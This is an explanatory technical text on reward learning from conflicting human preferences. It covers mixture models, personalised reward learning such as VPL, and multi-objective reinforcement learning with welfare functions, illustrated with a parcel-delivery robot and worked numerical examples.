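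Short rankings aren't always enough to show which preferences the same experts share. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four items, which can be adapted to a robot that delivers parcels. The robot can deliver a parcel fast, deliver it carefully, bring it back to the post room or leave it in a corridor. All the experts prefer delivery to failure. Half prefer fast delivery to careful delivery, and half would rather have a failed parcel brought back than left. If nobody makes mistakes, comparisons of two outcomes can't show whether the experts who prefer fast delivery also want failed parcels brought back. Rankings of three can't either, because any three outcomes include only one of the two disputed choices. A ranking of all four can. So can two ordinary comparisons, one for each disputed choice, if a tag shows that they came from the same person, so a long ranking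 provides some of the same information as an expert index.

Myers and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, with unlimited answers, rankings of K clips are enough to recover M rewards, apart from exceptional cases, if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. The brackets mean rounding down, and "!" is the factorial. Six clips are therefore enough for two rewards, and eight are enough for six. Li and colleagues use a related result that when K is at most 2M − 1, some different mixtures produce exactly the same rankings.

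*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise comparisons alone are enough to identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. Counting the unknowns suggests why. Five clips form ten pairs, which give ten preference percentages, while two rewards and the share of experts who hold each have only nine unknowns. One exception is when experts are split equally between exactly opposite goals, because every pair then comes out at 50%. In other cases, the learner has to detect the second group by small departures from the Bradley–Terry curve, which takes many labels and assumes that people follow the curve closely.

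Methods that learn from pairs have done poorly in practice. Li and colleagues tested several methods on UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model answers scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and treated each criterion as a group. Three methods that fit mixtures to pairs assigned about 27% of the rankings to the right criterion, when guessing would give 25%. MoPLEx, which uses longer rankings, assigned 71% correctly. It lengthens the rankings by generating extra answers and placing them below the ones already ranked, on the assumption that they are worse. In a check, over 81% of the extra answers did score lower than the originals.

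### Choosing what to rank, and the robot tests

Ranking six clips takes effort, so Myers and colleagues choose each set of clips to be as informative as possible. The learner keeps many guesses about the rewards and shares, weighted by how well they fit the answers so far. It calculates the information gain of each candidate set by taking the overall uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if one of the guesses were known to be true.

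Suppose two guesses are equally likely, and one predicts that the fast clip will win 88% of the time while the other predicts 12%. The overall prediction is 50%, and an answer gives 0.47 bits of information about which guess is right. If both guesses predict 50%, the overall prediction is still 50%, but an answer gives no information about which is right. PEBBLE's rule of asking about pairs near 50% treats both cases the same, and would keep selecting a lobby question on which two groups' answers cancel out.

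Myers and colleagues first simulated 100 pairs of experts in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and had each pair rank 15 sets of six clips. As the experts ranked more sets, the typical error of a model with two rewards fell, while that of a model with one reward stayed about the same. In further simulations, choosing sets by information gain took about 35% less data than choosing them at random to reach the same accuracy. Controllers trained on the resulting rewards also did better. The simulated experts followed the model's assumptions exactly, and the learner knew that there were two rewards.

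Two online studies used rankings from real people. In LunarLander, 24 participants saw an instruction before each ranking, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The learner didn't see the instructions. In the other study, 13 pairs of people ranked videos of a real robot putting a banana on a shelf, according to their own preferences. Choosing questions by information gain took less data than choosing them at random to predict new rankings equally well, about 35% less in LunarLander and 10% less in the robot study. Nobody trained a robot on these answers, so the studies show that the method can predict rankings from people with mixed goals, but they don't show whether its controllers would satisfy those people. In LunarLander, each "expert" in the model was an instruction that all the participants sometimes followed, so the rewards did not correspond to individual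 people.

### Several heads, one score

Yuan and colleagues use ordinary pairs in PrefMoE, also without an expert index. Their reward model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which can judge a clip as a whole instead of one step at a time. It scores a clip as follows:

1. A shared part of the network processes the robot's situations and its actions over the length of the clip.
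2. Four reward heads, which are separate branches of the network, each combine this information in their own way and produce a reward for every step.
3. A small network called the gate uses a summary of the clip to give each head a weight, with the four weights adding up to 1.
4. The final reward is the weighted average, Σ_k g_k r_k, where g_k is the weight of head k and r_k is its reward.

The heads share the early processing because some things matter to every judge, such as whether the robot finishes the task. Yuan and colleagues expect people to differ more over qualities such as smoothness and efficiency, which depend on the combination of situation and action.

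Left alone, the gate can end up relying on a single head. In tests this happened within 1,000 passes through the data. Training therefore adds the penalty

0.01 × Σ_k (average weight of head k − 1/4)².

The sum is 0.75 when one head gets all the weight and zero when the heads have equal average weights. That includes the case where each head gets a weight of exactly a quarter on every clip, so the penalty keeps all the heads in use but doesn't make them differ.

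Each head in PrefMoE represents a pattern in the data, not a person. The gate's only input is the clip, so PrefMoE gives each clip one score whoever is judging. If Ada and Ben disagree about the lobby, it still predicts 50%. The Borda count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues should therefore apply to PrefMoE too. The heads let it apply different standards to different clips, such as giving more weight to smoothness in corridors and to distance from people in lobbies. Yuan and colleagues report that on a hopping task, one head seemed to specialise in a stable gait and another in forward progress.

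The PrefMoE experiments used labels from real people and trained the controllers on recorded data. The running and maze tasks came from D4RL, with labels from 100 annotators, and the robot-arm tasks came from MetaWorld, with labels from ten. The simple model in the table scores each step separately. RIME is the filter for suspect labels described earlier, adapted to recorded data, and PrefMMT is PrefMoE with only one head. On D4RL's scale, a random controller scores 0 and an expert one scores 100.

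| Tasks | Simple model | RIME | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running, walking and hopping (6 tasks) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| D4RL mazes (2 tasks) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| MetaWorld (5 tasks), success rate | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

PrefMoE's advantage over a single head is clear on D4RL and small on MetaWorld, where it was best on three of the five tasks. On the door-opening task, PrefMoE succeeded 75% of the time and PrefMMT 81%. Yuan and colleagues attribute such results to annotators mostly applying the same standard on those tasks. They give a similar explanation for what they describe as a narrow PrefMMT win on the medium-sized maze, but their table shows PrefMoE ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4.

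The best evidence that the heads help with disagreement comes from tests that varied the number of annotators but not the number of comparisons. With labels from ten people, PrefMoE and PrefMMT scored about equally. As the number rose to 100, PrefMMT's score fell and PrefMoE's hardly changed. However, a larger crowd can bring more kinds of error as well as more goals. When the researchers flipped an extra 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score and PrefMMT 74%, so the heads also help when the added contradictions are plain mistakes. Extra heads also make the network larger, and the tests did not include a single head enlarged to the same size.

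### Inferring a person's goal from a few answers

A model can predict different answers from Ada and Ben for the same pair only if it has some information about who is answering. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from the person's other answers. Its method, variational preference learning (VPL), needs only an anonymous index for each person.

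An encoder network takes a few of that person's labelled pairs and produces a cloud of points, a Gaussian distribution that represents what the person might want. A point z drawn from the cloud is the goal vector. The reward model then scores a situation s as r(s, z), so Ada's vector can favour speed and Ben's caution. The two networks train together on

loss = preference loss given z + φ × KL(cloud ‖ reference Gaussian).

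This loss has the same form as the one in Xue and colleagues' pooling method, except that the clouds here describe people instead of situations. Its second term discourages the encoder from describing a person in more detail than the answers justify.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so one goal vector might produce rewards in the hundreds and another rewards near zero. Poddar and colleagues found that this made it harder to train one controller for all the goals. They replaced the reward of a situation with the average probability that somebody with goal z would prefer it to other situations in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1, and is in effect a Borda count for one inferred goal instead of for the whole crowd.

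The controller also receives the goal vector z as an input. During training, the program draws many goal vectors from the reference distribution and rewards the controller according to each one. A new person answers a few questions, from which the program infers z. It then runs the same controller with that z, without further training.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with simulated people. In a maze, each person wanted the robot to reach one of two places. A single reward averaged the two goals, and the controller headed for the wrong place. VPL did almost as well as a controller that was given each person's goal. In a simulated home, most people wanted a bowl on the desk. The single reward captured only that preference, while VPL recovered the preferences of all five simulated users. With 100 users, each with their own ranking of five locations, VPL still clearly outperformed a single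 reward.

Some questions reveal little about a person because everybody gives the same answer. Choosing the questions expected to reveal the most about z halved the number needed. In a test on language data, VPL still beat the single-reward methods when a quarter of a newcomer's answers were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than a single reward. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that all the preferences in their experiments were synthetic.

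Later work has found that the goal vector can stop carrying information. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL on language-model answers with four types of simulated user, who cared about the same four criteria as in the UltraFeedback test. At every setting they tried, the encoder gave all users practically the same cloud, a failure called posterior collapse. VPL predicted about 57% of preferences correctly, the same as with one reward.

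Kim and Kim suggest that noisy labels make the vector z unreliable early in training, so the reward model learns to predict from the answers' text alone. Once the model ignores z, the encoder can reduce the KL term to zero by assigning everyone the reference distribution. Poddar and colleagues earlier reported an eight-point advantage on similar data, but they used a different language model and set φ to zero.

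Kim and Kim's remedy is to create an artificial opposite of each user by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair. The centres of the two users' clouds should then be mirror images, μ and −μ. Training penalises departures from this symmetry, which an encoder cannot achieve if it treats all users alike. Together with two changes to the network, this prevented collapse at every setting and raised accuracy on the four-type data to about 62%. That is a modest improvement over learning one reward, and the users were again simulated.

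### How several rewards can still lead to one controller

VPL trains a single controller in the sense that one network serves everybody. On the delivery robot, setting z to Ada's goal produces fast passes and setting it to Ben's produces careful ones. This works well for a bowl in somebody's own kitchen. In a shared lobby, the robot can pass a visitor at only one speed, so somebody still has to decide whose z to use, and the visitor may not have answered any questions.

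A designer can instead combine the rewards before training the controller. Suppose the robot has a third option, passing the visitor at half speed, which is too slow for Ada and too close for Ben.

| Behaviour | Ada's reward | Ben's reward | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Half speed | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Careful | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Averaging the rewards leaves fast and careful driving tied, so one expert gets 5 and the other 3, and a small change in the estimates decides which expert gets 5. In this case, learning two rewards and averaging them is no better than pooling. The two methods give different results when one expert cares more than the others. In the earlier example of Ben's strong preference against two weak ones, pooling narrowly favoured fast driving, but adding the separate rewards would favour careful driving. As before, though,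 Ben may seem to have a strong preference only because he answers consistently.

A compromise rule could choose the behaviour that is best for whoever does worst, which here is half speed. Neither expert's reward falls to 3, but both give up 1.5 compared with their favourite, and the average is lower. The choice also depends on the absolute level of each expert's rewards, which comparisons can't measure. Adding 1 to all of Ben's rewards changes none of the predictions about his answers, but it raises the lower score for fast driving to 4, and the rule then chooses fast. Averaging avoids this problem because the added constant raises every option's average equally. Another approach treats speed and safety as separate objectives from the start and leaves the balance between them open.

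### How many groups, and whether they are people

Critics object that the designer has to choose the number of rewards. Myers and colleagues had to set it to two in advance, and MoPLEx also needs it in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting models with different numbers of rewards and comparing them. Li and colleagues did something similar on data with 12 simulated types of person, and found no significant gain from allowing more than 12. With real people there may be no such clear stopping point. Chhan and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups in their crowd, but this detected the minority only in clips on which the groups disagreed.

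VPL avoids the choice by placing people in a continuous space, where Ben can be slightly more cautious than a colleague without either belonging to a "cautious group". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also needs no predefined groups, and it needs no annotator tags. It learns a collection of rewards and trains a separate language model on each. For each pair of options, the fraction of rewards that rank an option higher should match the fraction of people who prefer it. But in the parcel example, two different collections match every pair equally well. One of them combines a preference for fast delivery with a preference for having failed parcels brought back, and perhaps nobody holds both views.

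Even a well-fitted group may not correspond to a set of people. For Myers and colleagues this is an advantage, since the same driver can contribute to the timid reward on one day and the aggressive one on another. It becomes a problem when someone treats the groups as social groups. Li and colleagues warn that their method could learn spurious links between preferences and demographics. A group can also consist of mistaken judgements. If Ben misread the instructions and always chose the worse clip, a model that attributes disagreement to different goals would learn a separate reward from his choices, and a controller using that reward would aim for collisions.

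Small groups are easy to miss, particularly without an index of who gave each answer. If 5% of answers come from people with an unusual goal, there is a 46% chance that a set of 15 rankings includes none of them. A larger sample would include some, but the learner might still treat those few rankings as mistakes by the majority. An index helps because several consistent answers from one person are harder to explain as mistakes. In VPL, a person with a rare goal can also get a suitable vector even when most people want something else, as happened with the simulated users who didn't want the bowl on the desk. But the encoder must have been trained on data from similar people, or it may treat the newcomer as having the most similar common goal.

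## The view that the conflict should be treated as several objectives with an open trade-off

Ada can contradict herself as much as Ben contradicts her. On Monday she judges two clips by speed and picks the fast one. On Tuesday, after a visitor complains, she judges them by safety and picks the careful one. Recording which expert gave each label doesn't help, because both labels came from Ada. A program that estimates reliability would treat her as someone who guesses, and a program that fits one goal to each person would give her a goal halfway between speed and safety. Tagging each label with the goal it served would remove the contradiction, as well as the one between Ada and Ben, without recording who gave each label.

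Supporters of this view sort judgements by objective and treat the balance between objectives as a separate decision that can be made after training. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to annotators who disagree. For example, some people want a self-driving car to drive aggressively to save time, while others prefer caution. Mu and colleagues argue that researchers can treat such conflicts as one task with several objectives, and train a controller that can follow any weighting of them.

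### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

A vector reward gives each step a separate score for each objective. Over a whole trip, the delivery robot might earn 7 for speed and 3 for safety, written (7, 3). One controller dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, so (7, 3) dominates (6, 3). A controller that no other controller dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such controllers is the Pareto front. Neither (7, 3) nor (3, 7) dominates the other, so choosing between them requires some other criterion.

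Most training algorithms need a single number, so a scalarisation turns the vector into one. The usual choice is a weighted sum,

score = Σ w_i R_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1,

where R_i is the total reward on objective i. With a weight of 0.7 on speed, (7, 3) scores 5.8 and (3, 7) scores 4.2. Swapping the weights swaps the scores.

A welfare function is a scalarisation based on a standard of fairness between the objectives. The max–min rule rates a controller by its lowest score. Nash welfare uses the geometric mean of the scores, which ranks controllers in the same order as the product. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores and gives more weight to the lower ones, whichever objectives they belong to.

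Suppose the robot can use only three controllers, with the scores in the table. The last row describes a robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between fast and careful driving.

| Controller | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum, with weight w on speed | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Half speed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss, average over many trips | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

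No weighted sum selects half speed. It always scores 4, while the other two controllers score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of those is always at least 5. Yet neither of them dominates half speed, and both the max–min rule and Nash welfare select it (the Nash products are 0, 0 and 16). If half speed scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it too. Weighted sums can find only the controllers on the convex hull, the outer edge of the front. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to train on welfare functions directly.

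The coin toss averages (5, 5), which beats half speed on both objectives, so half speed is no longer Pareto-optimal if only long-run averages matter, as they might for an electricity bill. But no single trip scores (5, 5), and a visitor in the lobby during a fast trip meets a robot with a safety score of 0. If every trip has to be acceptable, half speed is the only option.

Applying the max–min rule to the averages gives 5 for the coin toss. Applying it to each trip and then averaging the results gives 0, compared with 4 for half speed. A weighted sum gives the same figure in either order, so a designer who uses one may never notice that the order can matter.

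Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the welfare of each run. They proved that finding an approximately optimal controller for Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even in tasks small enough to list every situation in a table. Their practical algorithm allows the choice of action to change during a run, which can help because the most useful next step depends on the points the robot already has. At (8, 1), another point for speed raises the product from 8 to 9, while a point for safety raises it to 16. In their experiments, the algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than mixtures of controllers that were each optimal for some weighted sum, which is the type of solution the coin toss represents.

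### Rewards from demonstrations, weights from comparisons

If nobody has written down the objectives, the learner has to get them from people. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns the objectives from several experts' demonstrations and the weights from comparisons.

1. Each expert demonstrates the task. For each one, the program trains a controller to imitate the demonstrations and a second network to tell the imitation from the original. The second network supplies a reward for behaving like that expert.
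2. The program divides each reward by the total that the imitating controller earns, so that the rewards have similar scales.
3. It starts with a wide range of non-negative weights, all equally likely, and trains a new controller on the average weighted sum.
4. It shows a judge two recent trajectories and asks which is better.
5. It updates its beliefs about the weights, then continues training with the new average. Steps 4 and 5 repeat.

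The update uses the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted gap:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(Σ_k w_k × (gap between i and j on reward k)).

Suppose Ada's reward is 2 higher for the fast clip and Ben's is 2 higher for the careful one. The program starts with two equally likely sets of weights, 0.8 for Ada's reward and 0.2 for Ben's, or the reverse. Under the first set, the fast clip's weighted reward is 1.2 higher than the careful clip's, so the predicted chance that the judge picks it is 77%. Under the second set, it is 1.2 lower and the chance is 23%. If the judge picks the careful clip, the probability of the second set rises from 50% to 77%, and the average weights become about 0.34 for Ada's reward and 0.66 for Ben's.

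The program therefore needs a label showing who gave each demonstration, but the comparisons all come from one judge. If Ada and Ben both answered them, the program would pool their answers and produce weights somewhere between those each of them would choose. Peschl and colleagues say that a single expert has to determine the final trade-off.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot moved around a 6 × 6 grid containing six lost people and a fire extinguisher. It earned a hand-written reward for time spent at the extinguisher, and learned a second reward from 50 simulated demonstrations of rescuing people. A simulated judge always preferred the trajectory in which the robot saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. After ten comparisons, the controller consistently saved all six people. After 25, it saved 5.76 on average but spent more time at the extinguisher,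 40 of its 75 steps. Research on swarms of robot boats also sets a task reward against human preferences.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which fits a single reward model, received 1,000 comparisons from the same judge. Its controller saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues suggest that a single model can lose what it learned about the fire while it learns to save more people. The test was uneven, though, because the single model had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward. The extra comparisons were meant to compensate.

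In the second experiment, a simulated delivery robot moved through a 16 × 16 grid with 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and eight vases that broke if the robot stepped on them. One simulated expert demonstrated helping and another demonstrated cleaning, and both avoided the vases. The judge compared trajectories by how closely they matched a target ratio, such as three deliveries for every person helped and every tile cleaned. With 25 comparisons per run, most controllers came close to their targets. The controllers broke more vases when deliveries had a high weight, because the hand-written delivery reward did not account for vases.

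A hostile judge couldn't undo what the two demonstrators agreed on. When the judge always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases, and only the two learned rewards were in use, the robot still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both rewards discouraged breaking vases, and their weights couldn't be negative, so no weighting could reward it. This protection works only if every objective discourages the harm. It also prevents a judge from correcting a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

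Peschl and colleagues also tested how the judge's mistakes affected the weights. The controller's distance from the target ratio rose sharply when the judge answered 10% of the 50 questions at random, and rose more slowly as the share of random answers increased further. Choosing the questions still helped, as chosen questions with 30% random answers gave slightly better results than randomly selected questions with no random answers.

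The rule for choosing questions is meant to find a pair on which either answer would rule out many possible weights. Its formula picks the pair whose average predicted chance is closest to 50%, so, like PEBBLE's rule, it does not distinguish disagreements from ties. It still worked better than random choice here.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, estimate how many comparisons it takes to learn such weights. The estimate grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. They only outline their argument, which assumes that the scores on each objective are known. *MORAL* learns its rewards from demonstrations, so errors in those rewards would add to the errors in the weights.

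### Labels given under stated weights

Mu and colleagues use comparisons instead of demonstrations. Their judge receives a set of weights with each pair of clips and says which clip is better if, for example, speed counts for 70% and safety for 30%. The program stores the weights with the answer and fits a vector reward using the same weighted Bradley–Terry formula, but here the weights are known and the rewards have to be learned.

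Suppose the fast clip is better by 4 on speed and worse by 2 on safety. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model then answers as follows.

| Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Weighted gap | Chance of picking the fast clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |

The same judge now picks different clips without contradicting herself. The program can recover the gaps of 4 and −2 from the top and bottom rows. It can separate the objectives only if the stated weights vary, because equal weights alone would show only that the two gaps average 1, which is also true of gaps of 10 and −8.

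The theorems assume a judge who can compare any two clips under any weights, never contradicts herself under the same weights, and answers according to a true vector reward. Given long enough clips, the controller she ranks highest under a set of weights is Pareto-optimal. This can fail when a weight is zero. If only speed counts, for example, a controller scoring (10, 0) ties with one scoring (10, 5), which dominates it. Trying every set of weights recovers the whole front if it is convex, meaning it has no dent like the one at half speed.

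For a front with dents, Mu and colleagues prove that labels about one objective at a time are enough. The program gets separate labels for speed and safety, and discards a controller only if another beats it on both. It keeps half speed because fast driving is better on speed but worse on safety. However, the algorithm in their experiments trains its controller on weighted sums, so it would never choose half speed, even though the labels are enough to identify it.

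The theorems also require much longer clips than the 3 to 10 steps used in the experiments. Suppose each step counts 1% less than the one before, rewards are at most 1 per step, and any two clips differ by at least 1 in total. The bound then requires clips of about 530 steps. Six steps covered a whole episode in one task, but episodes in another lasted up to 50 steps.

A program stood in for the human judge. It computed each clip's weighted sum from the true reward and always chose the clip with the higher sum. In each round, it judged 300 pairs of clips under ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 labels. At the pace of the contractors in the 2017 study, one round would take a person two and a half to four hours. Nobody tested whether people can judge a clip as if safety had a weight of 30%.

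Mu and colleagues used two measures to compare their controllers with ones that the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Expected utility is the average weighted score over randomly drawn weights. Hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that the controllers dominate, measured from a chosen worst point. In the parcel example, fast and careful driving together have an expected utility of 7.5 and a hypervolume of zero, measured from (0, 0). Adding half speed raises the hypervolume to 16 but leaves the expected utility at 7.5.

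On three small benchmark tasks, the controllers trained on labels came close in expected utility to those trained on the true rewards. The label-trained controllers had higher hypervolume in a task with six nutrients to collect, but lower hypervolume in a task where a robot gathers gold and gems while avoiding enemies. Mu and colleagues think the learned reward was too imprecise in the robot task because the true rewards were rare.

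Mu and colleagues also tested two control problems. In one, the controller charged and discharged an energy store, balancing electricity cost against wear. In the other, it drove on a three-lane highway, with rewards for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. Training on labels gave higher expected utility than training on the true reward in both tasks, and higher hypervolume on the highway. They attribute this to the flexibility of preferences. But the simulated judge computed every label from the true reward, so the labels added no information about the goal. The gain presumably came from the learned reward being easier to train on. The highway results fit this explanation, because the controller trained on the true reward improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly.

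### Judging clips by their fairness

A judge who thinks neither objective should score badly can't express that view through stated weights. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026) therefore bases the comparisons on welfare. The program learns a vector reward from these comparisons and trains the controller to maximise a welfare function. An earlier workshop version by the same researchers, *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), used the generalised Gini function. With a weight of 2/3 on the lower score and 1/3 on the higher, this function gives fast driving 3.3 and half speed 4.

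An ordinary reward model can't always reproduce such judgements, because it scores each step and adds up the results. Suppose one minute of hurrying scores (10, 0) for speed and safety, and one minute of caution scores (0, 10). A judge using the max–min rule gives two minutes of either a welfare of 0, and one minute of each a welfare of 10. But if a single reward scores hurrying at *a* and caution at *b*, the mixed clip gets *a* + *b*, which is halfway between 2*a* and 2*b* and so can't be higher than both. A vector reward avoids the problem by adding up speed and safety separately before applying the welfare function.

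Siddique and colleagues report that their controllers balanced efficiency and fairness even when the simulated judges were short-sighted, deviated from the intended standard or gave corrupted answers. The results support using the method when judges care about fairness but make mistakes. They don't show whether real experts would compare clips by welfare. Ada, for example, might pick whichever clip is faster. Some welfare functions also make each label less informative. Under the max–min rule, an answer depends only on the lowest score in each clip, so the program learns little about an objective that never scores lowest.

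### Somebody has to choose the trade-off

Critics object that separating the objectives leaves the original conflict in place, since Ada and Ben can disagree about the weights as easily as they disagreed about the clips. One reply is that the weights can be chosen after training. Mu and colleagues' controller takes them as an input, so an operator can raise the weight on cost when electricity is expensive without retraining it. *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2024), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, proposes a similar method, GPB PPO, which trains one controller on many different preferences so that it can adapt to a new expert's preference or a change of mind without retraining. This controller also takes the expert's preference as an input, so the preference must still be obtained separately.

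Waiting to set the weights lets people first watch what the robot does under different weights, which is easier than deciding in advance what 30% for safety should mean. But somebody still has to set the weights for a shared lobby, just as somebody has to set VPL's goal vectors. Who may set them is partly a question of authority, and experts may exaggerate if they know that their answers determine the weights.

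Another reply is to choose a welfare function and let it determine the weights. In a grid of four rooms with three objectives, *FairDICE* found weights during training that maximised Nash welfare. Lowering the weights on the second and third objectives increased the return on the first, but reduced Nash welfare and a standard index of fairness. For the delivery robot, applying the max–min rule to average scores implies equal weights, because any other weights would favour either fast or careful driving. Equal weights alone would leave fast driving, careful driving and the coin toss tied at 5, but the welfare function also breaks this tie.

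This replaces a choice of weights with a choice of welfare function, which may be easier to defend because it doesn't name a favoured objective. But Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a controller trained to be fair under one fixed set of user preferences doesn't generalise to users with different ones. They instead train a set of fair controllers, and somebody then has to choose one.

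The effect of weights and welfare functions also depends on how the designer measures each objective. Suppose two controllers score (6, 3) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. The max–min rule picks the second. If the designer doubles the safety scale, the scores become (6, 6) and (4, 8), and the rule picks the first. Nash welfare picks the first on both scales, since doubling one objective doubles every product. But adding 5 to both speed scores changes the original products from 18 and 16 to 33 and 36, which reverses its choice. As before, comparisons can't reveal such a constant. *MORAL* divides each expert's reward by what the controller imitating that expert earns, which makes the scales more comparable but is also a decision about how much each expert's objective should count.

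### Objectives that nobody can name

Another objection is that people often can't say which objectives they are using. In the master's thesis *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi criticises Mu and colleagues' method for this reason, since it needs a judge who knows exactly what the dimensions of the reward are. If several users don't know them, each may judge by a different objective. The stated weights would then be wrong, and the program would mix the judgements as pooling does.

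Bianconi's alternative is to let the expert choose a clip, call the two equal, or call them "incomparable". An expert might give the last answer when one clip is better in some ways and worse in others, without having to list the ways. A single reward can represent a consistent ranking if no pairs are incomparable, but incomparable pairs show that the program needs more than one dimension.

In a series of pairs that runs from "much faster but much less safe", through "identical", to "much slower but much safer", the probability of the answer "incomparable" should be close to 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The loss for that answer is then close to zero at both ends and infinite in the middle. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so it can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. The main theoretical result is that any model with these properties has a loss that isn't convex in general,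 so a program that adjusts the rewards step by step may stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

Two such models fitted the data well when Bianconi tested them on a 5 × 5 grid with two or three conflicting rewards. A simulated expert labelled 44,850 pairs of trajectories, and ten different starting points led to nearly the same loss. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model's score for predicting the labels fell from 0.90 with all the pairs to 0.68 with 5,000 and 0.31 with 500. A third model had a convex loss, but it learned the same reward for every dimension, so it didn't separate the objectives. Bianconi gave the program the true number of objectives and didn't train a controller on the learned rewards.

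The option to call two clips incomparable helps most when one person feels the conflict. Ada might use it for the fast and careful clips after the visitor's complaint. But if she cares only about speed and Ben only about safety, each will confidently pick a clip, and the group's two objectives will appear in the labels only as contradictory preferences.

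## What a learner can and cannot tell without knowing who is speaking

When Ada's and Ben's answers are pooled, their confident contradictions can look exactly like the answers of someone with no opinion. Supporters of pooling accept this ambiguity, while those who estimate how much to trust each expert, or who estimate several goals, try to remove it. How much they can remove depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how real people judge.

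### Two opposed experts and one indifferent one

Suppose the fast clip is better by 2 on Ada's reward and worse by 2 on Ben's. Ada picks it 88% of the time and Ben 12%. If a program sends each question to one of them at random and doesn't record which, the chance that the answer is "fast" is

½σ(2) + ½σ(−2) = ½σ(2) + ½(1 − σ(2)) = ½.

The 2 drops out, so the result would be the same if each of them cared ten times as much. Suppose Cara, who doesn't mind how the robot crosses the lobby, answers all the questions instead. Her gap is zero, and σ(0) is also ½. In both cases, any particular series of n answers has a probability of (½)^n, so collecting more answers would not help the program tell the two cases apart.

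An uneven split doesn't necessarily help. If 60% of the experts are like Ada and 40% like Ben, the fast clip wins 0.6σ(2) + 0.4σ(−2), or about 58% of the time. The same formula describes a single expert who shares Ada's goal and presses the wrong key on 40% of the questions. If the two groups' goals are opposed on every pair of clips, the formulas match on every pair, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels produces the same ranking (the Borda count) either way. The designer should respond to a careless expert by collecting more labels and training the robot to hurry, but if the experts are divided, 40% of them would object to the result.

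Most real goals overlap, and the overlap lets the program distinguish a divided crowd from a careless expert, even with unlinked labels. Suppose everybody prefers a clip of an ordinary trip to one in which the robot hits a wall, by a gap of 4. Ada and Ben will each avoid the crash 98% of the time, whereas someone who presses the wrong key on 40% of the questions will choose the crash 40% of the time. The labels still don't distinguish Ada and Ben from Cara, who also dislikes crashes.

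### Linking two answers

A tag that shows which answers came from the same person removes this ambiguity. Suppose each expert answers two equivalent questions, for example about a fast and a careful pass in two similar lobbies. Ada gives the same kind of answer both times if she picks "fast" twice or "careful" twice:

0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79.

Ben's figure is also 79%, because his calculation has the same two terms in reverse order. Cara's is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. So the program can tell two opposed experts from one indifferent one by comparing answers that have the same tag. The tag could be a random number, because the calculation doesn't use anyone's name, job or history.

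The table shows two other ways to get an even split in the lobby. In the last row, Ada shares the questions with someone who gives the opposite answers everywhere.

| Who is answering | "Fast" chosen in the lobby | Crash avoided | Linked lobby answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 50% | 98% | 79% |
| Cara | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| Someone who presses the wrong key half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
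| Ada and a reversed expert | 50% | 50% | 79% |

The lobby percentages are identical, but no two rows match in both of the other columns.

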